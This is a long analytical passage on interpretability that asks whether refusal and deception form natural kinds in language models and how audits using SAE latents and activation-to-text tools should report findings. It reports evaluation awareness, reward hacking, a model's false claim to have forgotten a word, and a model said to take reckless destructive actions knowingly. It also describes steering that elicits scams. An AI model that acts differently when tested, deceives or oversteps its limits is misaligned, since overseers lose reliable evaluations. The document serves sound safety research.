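For each set, the direction is the average activation on 32 requests the model should decline minus the average on 32 benign requests. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the full range was much wider.

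| Pair of sets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Indeterminate and unsupported | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and unsupported | 0.50 |
| General safety and humanizing | 0.23 |
| XSTest and incomplete | −0.06 |

Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because different samples from the same set gave directions with an average similarity of at least 0.95. Some sets contain only about 50 requests, so their samples overlap, but the directions from larger sets were just as stable.

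Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the two types of refusal have nothing in common, because Joad and colleagues used the same pool of benign requests for ten of the 11 sets. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, unsupported requests and benign requests are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

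Much of the typical similarity between directions may reflect differences between the collections that the requests come from. Four of the safety sets come from a benchmark called SorryBench, so their benign requests come from a different collection. Their directions have an average cosine of 0.48 with those of the four capability and underspecification sets. The general safety set and the XSTest set each take their benign requests from the same collection as their other requests, and their average with the same four sets is only 0.18. The SorryBench directions are still much closer to one another, with an average of 0.81.

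A clustering algorithm grouped the 11 directions into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for capability limits and underspecification. The XSTest direction was labeled "over-refusal", but the requests on its refused side were the benchmark's unsafe ones, which makes its placement in the safety cluster less surprising.

The clusters match the human categories only broadly. They barely reflect the distinction between capability limits and underspecification. The indeterminate direction is closer to the unsupported direction (cosine 0.80) than to the incomplete one (0.69), although people would group indeterminate requests with incomplete ones. The direction for professional advice lies partly between the clusters, with a cosine of 0.67 with the indeterminate direction and 0.51 with general safety. Eleven directions are too few to show whether there is a real gap between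 the two clusters or a gradual transition.

### Different directions, similar effects

Joad and colleagues then strengthened each direction in turn and tested the models on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. Whichever direction they strengthened, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of each set. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals only moderately in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

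This looks paradoxical, since nearly perpendicular directions should have different effects. It is partly a ceiling effect, because differences between the directions can't show once a model refuses almost everything. At 30 per cent of that strength, the four capability and underspecification directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 per cent of benign requests, while the other seven made it refuse 56 to 82 per cent.

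The rest of the explanation is that later layers may respond to only part of each direction. As an invented example, let *r* be the direction that later layers read when they settle on a refusal, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be perpendicular to *r* and to each other. Consider the directions

*d*₁ = 0.7*r* + 0.71*s*₁ and *d*₂ = 0.7*r* + 0.71*s*₂.

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.49, but both push the activation equally far along *r*, so they have the same effect on how often the model refuses. The remainders *s*₁ and *s*₂ can still affect the wording.

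Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied two small models and found direct evidence that different refusal vectors act through largely the same connections. They obtained refusal vectors by three methods and traced which connections in the network carried each vector's effect. The cosSimilarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, a circuit containing about a tenth of the connections accounted for 85 per cent of the effect. These circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent, and each vector still worked when restricted to a circuit found for another. A random circuit of twice the size carried less than 10 per cent of the effect. However, all three vectors were for refusals of harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that refusals of incomplete requests use the same connections.

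Similar effects are weak evidence of similar representations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if small changes along some direction don't affect the output, one can add that direction to any steering vector without changing what the vector does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify which vector the model itself uses. Their experiments, on traits such as formality and sentiment, are weaker support for this than their argument. In one case, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects, but this would also happen if neither had much effect.

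The directions differ more clearly in how the model refuses. When Joad and colleagues strengthened the humanizing direction and asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, it said it was not a person. With the incomplete direction, it said it didn't understand, and with the professional advice direction, it added that it was not a lawyer. A language model sorted 25 replies per direction by the reason given. Gemma cited its limitations in all the refusals produced by the humanizing and unsupported directions, and safety or ethics in all those produced by the advice direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason even under the humanizing direction.

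### A shared core of latents

To explain why such different directions work alike, Joad and colleagues used SAEs. For each set, they ranked latents by how much more often they fired on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384. At each of three depths in Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. They describe these shared latents as a reusable core of refusal, alongside others specific to particular styles and subjects.

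Eleven random lists would share almost no latents, but the core may still be much smaller than it appears. If fewer than 1,000 latents distinguish refused from answered requests, the rest of each list is filled with latents that don't, and these may be the same ones in every list. The shared pool of benign requests also increases overlap, because a latent that rarely fires on those requests is more likely to be included in nearly every list. Shortening the lists or requiring a minimum difference in firing rates would give a better estimate of the core's size.

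Evidence from smaller groups of latents is more convincing. Strengthening just the top ten latents for a set usually increased refusals, whereas strengthening ten random latents had a much weaker effect. Some of the specialised latents had recognisable subjects, such as anonymous threats, exact predictions of the future, or requests to transcribe audio.

The labels of the shared latents depended on which examples the labelling model saw. It called one latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" when it saw examples from all the sets, and "Unsupported modality request" when it saw only requests beyond a model's abilities. Joad and colleagues call such latents polysemous. But a latent for something more general, such as a request a model won't fulfil, could have received the same two labels, because each set of examples shows only one reason for declining.

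### Subject matter, wording or refusal

The clusters could reflect the choice of prompts rather than anything about refusal, so Joad and colleagues checked several explanations. The clusters don't simply follow the source of the data. The CoCoNot benchmark supplied all four capability and underspecification sets, but its safety requests fell into the safety cluster. The source still has some effect, since the CoCoNot safety direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the directions for those four sets, compared with 0.48 for the SorryBench directions.

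They also had a language model label the subject of every request. Each set covered many of the 18 subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each set has its own subject, but the sets could still differ in their mix of subjects or in the length or phrasing of their requests.

Joad and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the requests to invite a different type of refusal while keeping the same subject, then computed new directions from the rewritten requests. Turning safety requests into capability requests gave a direction that raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites the other way gave directions that raised safety explanations from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing,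 but one clear success in six attempts supports a weaker claim, that the reason has some influence apart from the subject.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 groups of four closely matched requests. In one type of group, all four requests ask for a phone number. A model should decline two of them, one because the person is fictional and it can't know the answer, and the other because the person is real and the number is private. The other two change only the target, so that the model can answer. Each type of refusal therefore has its own control, which removes the built-in cosine of 0.5.

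Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, at the layer where they were most alike. Joad and colleagues found much lower values for most pairs of safety and non-safety sets, which suggests that differences in subject and wording account for much of the distance between their directions. However, the two studies used different types of request, and both of Son and colleagues' edits replace an unusual target with an ordinary one, which could make the directions somewhat more similar.

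Safety refusals and knowledge refusals still differed in some ways. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals. In the last layers, the common part of the two refusal directions was associated with words such as "sorry", while their difference separated words about law and privacy from words about availability. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

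Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, divide refusals by whether they are justified. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for mistaken refusals, such as declining to translate a violent sentence, varied with the task. Its cosine with the direction for justified refusals was at most about 0.41. Both directions are measured from the same average, taken over benign requests the model answered, so unrelated kinds of refusal could produce a similar cosine.

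Joad and colleagues' data allow a cleaner comparison between two directions. One runs from the average for answered harmful requests to the average for refused ones, and the other does the same for harmless requests. The directions have no average in common, and harmfulness is roughly constant within each. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.28, although repeated estimates of each direction had similarities of 0.86 and 0.77. Justified and mistaken refusals therefore seem to differ inside the model in more than the harmfulness of the request.

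The distance between directions also depends partly on how researchers compute them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between the difference of averages and a probe's direction for the same refusals in the same model. Changing the method can therefore shift the direction as much as changing the type of refusal.

### One kind or several

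Refusal can be one kind at the level of control and several at the level of representation, because different internal representations may trigger the same refusal mechanism. Someone who wants to predict when a model will refuse needs only the category "refusal", but someone investigating why it refused a harmless request has to distinguish the representations that can trigger it.

The category "refusal" supports predictions at the level of control. If strengthening a direction makes a model refuse one type of request, it will probably make it refuse others too. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that the main refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests in many languages besides English. This separation fails in the languages with the least training data, where the representation of harm seems to break down. At the level of representation, narrower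 categories predict more. Knowing that a direction comes from unsupported requests helps predict the reason Gemma will give for refusing, while the label "refusal" alone does not. Interventions that weaken safety refusals also tend to leave many other refusals in place.

An essentialist who required every refusal direction to have exactly the same internal make-up would have to reject refusal as a single category. On Boyd's view, a kind is a cluster of properties held together by a mechanism, and for refusal that mechanism could be a common route to the output. Cheng and colleagues' measure of overlap makes it easier to investigate Slater's question of when two mechanisms are the same, but researchers still have to decide what percentage of overlap is enough.

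Slater's test for a cluster is whether some of its properties reliably indicate the others. This test counts against including a judgement of harm in the refusal cluster. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless, and that some prompts suppress refusal while the representation of harm remains. An auditor who sees activity along a refusal direction can expect a refusal, but can't infer that the model has detected harm.

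The case for a single refusal category is weakest for incomplete requests, whose direction had the weakest effect in both Llama and Qwen. People also find these cases hard to classify. Three members of Joad and colleagues' team labelled 450 replies as refusals or not, and disagreed on about 11 per cent. One of these replies answered a request for a restaurant recommendation by asking what food the user's friend liked. The automatic classifier counted it as a refusal, but most people would call it a helpful question. If models treat requests for clarification differently from other refusals, the kind that exists at the level of control is narrower than the category of non-compliance that the 11 sets were meant to cover.

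## Safety-relevant features and what an audit can claim

A latent counts as "safety-relevant" because of something people worry about, much as a plant counts as a weed because somebody doesn't want it there. A botanist couldn't tell whether a mint plant is a weed by examining its leaves. Refusal and deception differ from this category in that they are at least things a model does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses "safety-relevant" for features that are "plausibly connected" to the ways in which AI systems can cause harm.

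A latent can therefore enter the category without any change in the network. If criminals found a new way to misuse orders for synthetic DNA, a latent for laboratory order forms would become safety-relevant. The members of the category also have little in common beyond their relevance to safety. A researcher who knows how a latent for insecure code behaves can infer almost nothing about a latent for flattery. Many weeds, by contrast, grow fast and produce many seeds, because those traits help on freshly dug soil. The category is still useful for deciding what to inspect first, but finding a safety-relevant latent in a model doesn't justify concluding that the model is dangerous.

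### How Anthropic chose its examples

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model. Nobody could read through that many latents, so they searched for ones related to harms they already had in mind. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept, listed the latents that fired most strongly, and read their automatic labels. Many of these latents tracked punctuation or particular words. To filter them out, the researchers often used several prompts and kept only latents that fired on all of them and stayed inactive on a contrasting set of prompts.

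For insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to the latents' activity on secure and vulnerable programs. For refusals, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the model producing the word "cannot" after a request for instructions on making methamphetamine. The latent that contributed most fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

Anyone who followed the same steps with prompts about gardening would find gardening-relevant latents. This is a reasonable way to search, but the resulting list depends on what the searchers thought of and how long they looked.

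Templeton and colleagues also checked that the latents affected behaviour. When they set the insecure-code latent to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Amplifying the scam-email latent could make the model write a scam it would normally refuse to write. The labels thus predicted effects that nobody had used to assign them. But these strengths are far outside the normal range, so the results show what a latent can do when amplified, not what it does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues made this point about a latent for hatred and slurs. Setting it to 20 times its maximum made the model produce racist rants, but this doesn't mean the model would produce them unprompted.

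In one case study, the model claimed to have forgotten a word when asked to, although a network of this type can't delete something from its context. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Raising it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. The latent's label didn't mention deception, even though raising the latent helped correct a false statement.

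Templeton and colleagues thought that the mere existence of safety-relevant latents shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. They distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying, and any model trained on human writing will have been trained on many stories of betrayal. Their "treacherous turns" latent fired on passages about companies that change their terms once a takeover is complete. Other latents, for destructive AI and for consciousness, fired when someone asked the model about itself. The researchers pointed out that a latent about harmful AI might activate while a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. They added that they hadn't shown any of these latents to be useful for safety, and that it was better to ask when the latents activate.

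### Reading activations as text

An SAE can describe an activation only with the entries on its list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

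‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text lets the reconstructor come closer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Initial training of both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

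The objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so two networks could in principle develop a code that people can't read. Initial training and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the texts readable, but a good reconstruction is not evidence that any particular sentence is correct. Some sentences are false. For example, if the input is about a historical dynasty, the NLA may name a king whom the input never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true.

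Auditors used NLAs when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA's texts repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led the auditors to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The evidence is good because the training data confirm the diagnosis without relying on the NLA. It also doesn't depend on whether "thinks the user is Russian" is a natural kind, because the auditors needed only a lead they could check.

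Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is harder to measure. Auditors care about it because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in the NLA's texts when the model hadn't voiced it. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth, since nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked two predictions. NLAs should report the suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after someone rewrites the tests to be more realistic. Both predictions were correct.

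Psychologists have a long-running argument about whether such checks are enough. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three views of what makes a measurement valid:

- On Denny Borsboom's causal view, the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the score.
- On the inferential view of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence must support the way people interpret and use the score.
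- On the view of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (the same Meehl who started taxometrics), the attribute gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other measurements, and researchers test whether those relations hold.

Freiesleben prefers the third view for language models because it doesn't require first proving that a model really has a human-like attribute. The two checks on evaluation awareness fit this view well, but they supply only two relations, which is a very small network. Both relations would also hold if the NLA were responding to artificial-sounding text. One could separate the two explanations with real messages that sound contrived, such as homework problems, and tests built from genuine conversations.

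Plain language has the same problem of categories, because someone still has to decide whether "this resembles a standard logic puzzle" counts as suspecting a test.

### Internal evidence in system cards

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's 2026 cards rely on internal evidence in several ways. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unspoken evaluation awareness and suppressed the internal representations associated with it. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of that card, an automated pipeline selected SAE latents for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), and used them to flag training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists labels that sound like diagnoses,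 such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If a flag only sends a transcript to someone who will read it, a bad label wastes little more than the reader's time.

Some statements in the cards go further. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", with only modest effects on behaviour so far. As worded, the claim is that the representations separate the two, which is fairly easy to establish. Showing that the model represents being tested would take more evidence, because tests also differ from real use in length, topic and style.

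Anthropic (2026) went further still in the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *claude fable 5*, an online copy of the card's summary, states that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Activity in a latent labelled "wrongdoing" would not be enough to support the claim about awareness, since the latent might respond to the type of action. A useful control would be to test the same action with the user's explicit permission. If the latent is just as active there, it tracks a type of action, such as deleting files, rather than rule-breaking.

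Behaviour still seems to affect the overall verdict more than latents do. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests.

However, behaviour and written reasoning are becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to decompose networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of the company's monitors are already built on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey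 doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for judging methods by objective tasks that stand in for concrete safety goals.

This pragmatic turn makes it less pressing to know whether a monitor is built from the network's own basic units, because the monitor can be useful either way. But people also quote the figures that monitors produce. In an account of the Mythos 5 card, the company Digital Applied (2026) reports that about 24 per cent of training episodes in certain coding environments contained hidden awareness of being graded. If the method caught 80 per cent of the aware episodes and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest, the true share would be 20 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the rest, the true share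 would be only 7 per cent. Both calculations assume that an episode either has this awareness or lacks it, since otherwise there is no true share to estimate.

### Two worlds behind one detector

Suppose an auditor has a detector that gives every conversation a deception score. In World A, 99 per cent of conversations have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1 per cent form a separate class whose scores have the same standard deviation but a mean of 4. In World B, there is no separate class, and all scores follow the first distribution.

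| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged in World A | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Share flagged in World B | 2.3% | 0.13% |

An auditor who uses a threshold of 2 and reports that the detector flagged "2 or 3 per cent" could be in either world. Moving the threshold changes the flagged share in both, but only in World A is there a fixed number behind it. Let *t* be the true positive rate, *e* the false positive rate and π the share of conversations in the class. The flagged share is then

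*f* = π*t* + (1 − π)*e*,

and solving for π gives

π = (*f* − *e*) / (*t* − *e*).

At a threshold of 2, the detector flags 97.7 per cent of the class and 2.28 per cent of the other conversations. The flagged share is 3.23 per cent, so the formula gives 0.95/95.4, or 1.0 per cent. At a threshold of 3, the two rates are 84.1 and 0.13 per cent, and the formula again gives 1.0 per cent.

World B has no such number to recover. The auditor could call every conversation above 2 deceptive and report 2.3 per cent, or use a cutoff of 3 and report about 0.14 per cent, and neither figure would be more accurate.

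She might not notice, because a set of labelled examples always yields some error rates. Suppose she tests the detector on blatant lies, which average 4, and on bland small talk, which averages −1. She then applies the formula in World B and gets 2.2 per cent at a threshold of 2 and 0.16 per cent at a threshold of 3. She should conclude from such a large discrepancy that something is wrong, but it doesn't prove that there is no class. The same bland examples would also produce a discrepancy in World A, with estimates of 3.2 and 1.2 per cent, because they make the detector look more precise than it is on ordinary conversations. She would have to measure false positives on conversations from the source she is auditing.

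If deception is a family of different mechanisms, comparing estimates at two thresholds may not reveal that the detector misses some of them. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are deceptive, but half of these rely on a mechanism that the detector doesn't respond to, so they score like honest ones. The formula gives 0.5 per cent at both thresholds, which is correct for the type of deception the detector detects but only half the true total.

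Published error rates make the correction possible. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a brief safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. The same arithmetic applies, although this isn't an interpretability method. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If they flagged 1.77 per cent of all conversations, the formula would give a prevalence of 1 per cent. This is an estimate of the share that the stronger classifier would flag, since the error rates were measured against its labels.

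The assessments also caught 94 per cent of the high-priority conversations, so the true positive rate depends on how serious the cases are. Suppose misuse becomes more serious but no more common, until every harmful conversation is high-priority. The flagged share rises to 1.93 per cent, and an auditor who still assumes a true positive rate of 78 per cent will estimate a prevalence of 1.2 per cent and wrongly report that misuse has become more common. Even if the class is real, differences of degree within it can make old error rates misleading.

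### Four claims

The number in a claim like "We found 40 deceptive features" depends heavily on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same model, and the latents that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens numbered roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million. The largest dictionary therefore had over eleven times as many candidates as the smallest.

If deception-related latents form a class, the auditor can estimate how many labels are wrong and correct the count, though the corrected count will apply only to that dictionary. If latents contribute to deception by degrees, she should report the distribution of a measured effect, such as how far the rate of lying falls when she switches each one off. If they form a family, she should group them by the type of deception they affect, because she can learn little about concealment from 40 latents that all contribute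 to bluffing. In all three cases, she should exclude latents that merely fire on novels about betrayal.

**"No deception feature fired."** This sounds reassuring, but it is the hardest of the four to support. If deception is a class and the detector flags none of *N* conversations, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its prevalence is below about

3 / (*N* × *t*).

With 10,000 conversations and a true positive rate of 80 per cent, the limit is 0.04 per cent. If the rate is only 5 per cent, the limit rises to 0.6 per cent, or up to 60 deceptive conversations. The claim therefore depends on an accurate estimate of *t*. Templeton and colleagues found it difficult to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, and thought their dictionaries were probably missing most of the model's features. Latents labelled "deception" have failed to fire while a model lied, so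 a low true positive rate is a realistic worry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

If deception is a dimension, a detector may flag nothing simply because its threshold is high. In World B, a detector with a threshold of 4 has a 73 per cent chance of flagging none of 10,000 conversations. The auditor should report the highest scores and describe the conversations that received them. If deception is a family of types, she needs a separate limit for each type and can't give one for types she hasn't tested.

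An audit can wrongly conclude that a new model has fewer deceptive conversations than the old one if the detector scores deception differently in the two models. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are deceptive in both models, but their average detector score is 4 in the old model and 3 in the new one. At a threshold of 3, the share of all conversations flagged falls from 1.0 to 0.6 per cent, although deception is just as common. If deceptive conversations form a real class, the auditor can correct for this by measuring the detector's error rates separately for each model.

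For a dimension, comparing the two models requires a common scale, which SAEs trained separately on them don't provide. Even with a common scale, the share of scores above a high threshold exaggerates small changes. In World B, lowering every score by a fifth of a standard deviation halves the share above 3, so it is better to compare whole distributions. For a family, an overall decline could hide an increase in one type, so each type needs its own comparison. Evaluation awareness complicates all three cases, because if the new model is better at recognising tests, its lower rate may apply only to tests.

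**"The detector will work on new cases."** Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. As an example of a claim that wasn't predictive, they cite a refusal feature that researchers found with chat data and that didn't carry over to web text.

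If the label marks a class, the detector has to find members that differ from the training examples in topic, wording and setting. If it marks a dimension, the auditor should test the ranking and the threshold separately, because the ranking can transfer when the threshold doesn't. If all scores are one standard deviation higher in a new setting, the detector ranks cases as well as before, but its false positive rate at a threshold of 3 standard deviations rises from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent. If the label covers a family, the auditor should leave out one type at a time during training and test on it. Success with bluffs, forgeries and white lies would make success with a fourth type more likely, but wouldn't guarantee it.

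### Auditing a graded score

None of this means that an audit needs a distinct class. In the 1950s, the British physicians Robert Platt and George Pickering argued over whether people with high blood pressure form a distinct group. Pickering thought they were just the upper end of a continuous range, and most doctors came to agree with him. They still treated high blood pressure because they knew that strokes and heart attacks become more common as it rises. American cardiologists lowered their definition from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017 because they had weighed the risks again, partly in light of trials of more intensive treatment, and not because they had discovered a new boundary in the population.

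An auditor can set a threshold in the same way. If it costs *c* to review a conversation and a review prevents an average loss of *L* whenever the conversation would have led to harm, reviewing is worthwhile when

P(harm | score) > *c* / *L*.

If a review costs £5 and the harm it would prevent costs £1,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.5 per cent. If harm follows 0.2 per cent of conversations that score 2 and 1 per cent of those that score 3, the threshold for review should be between 2 and 3. It should move if reviews become cheaper, even though nothing has changed inside the model. The assessments Zhang and colleagues use already include a priority score for human review, so reviewers can start with the most urgent cases.

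An honest summary of World B would then give the share of conversations that scored above 3, which is 0.13 per cent, and how often such conversations lead to harm. These two figures are more useful than a supposed prevalence and arguably more useful than a true prevalence.

This reply is convincing as long as the outcomes can be observed. Doctors can count strokes without a blood-pressure cuff, but successful deception may leave no trace, and Zhang and colleagues validate their flags against another classifier's verdicts, not against harm itself. A partial substitute is to test auditing methods on a model with a known problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with access to an NLA were better at finding the root cause than agents using other methods. Auditors can also wait for incidents to be discovered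 and check what scores those cases had received beforehand.

A blood pressure reading in millimetres of mercury also means the same thing in every patient, while a deception score read from activations applies only to one layer of one model. Lowering a patient's blood pressure usually helps the patient, but if developers train a model to lower its deception score, the score may fall while the deception continues. They would therefore need a second measure that isn't used in training.

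### What to disclose

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions that would justify their causal claims, as econometricians do. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." If steering along a latent changes the output, the intervention works, but another direction might have worked as well. To conclude that the latent is the model's own mechanism, a researcher has to assume that the SAE has found all of the network's basic units and that each has one meaning.

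Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of them. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but this adds little, because its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu also chose the papers by hand, so the results can't show how common the omission is. Their claim that *Scaling Monosemanticity* never states its assumptions explicitly seems a little harsh. In it, Templeton and colleagues name the two main hypotheses behind their method and say they can't be sure the method captures what they really care about. But these statements are scattered through a long paper, and an official who has to approve a model might not piece them together.

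An audit that relies on internal labels should therefore state the following in one place:

- **The dictionary or other tool.** This includes its size, layer, training text and the share of variance it explains. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65 per cent and learned from text that contained no chats in the format the model uses with its customers. It also includes any filtering. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and removing words they judged spurious. Filtering of this kind is sensible, but it could also remove the one odd reading that an auditor needed to see.
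- **The threshold.** The auditor should explain how she chose it and whether she did so before seeing the results. If she based it on costs, she should give them so that readers with different priorities can work out their own.
- **The distribution.** Readers need the scores of all cases, including those below the threshold, and before any step that turns small values into zeros. If the audit estimates a prevalence, it should give the estimate at several thresholds, with the error rates and the source of the labels.
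- **The null model.** The auditor should run the same procedure where there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights. She could also repeat the search for "deceptive" latents with prompts about an innocuous topic. If steering along the gardening latents changes the rate of lying about as much, the original list isn't specific to deception.
- **The transfer tests.** These should cover other topics, other types of the behaviour, other prompt formats and later versions of the model, with a separate result for each. An average AUROC of 0.9 could come from ten settings that all score 0.9, or from eight perfect ones and two at chance, and an auditor should know if hers is one of the two.
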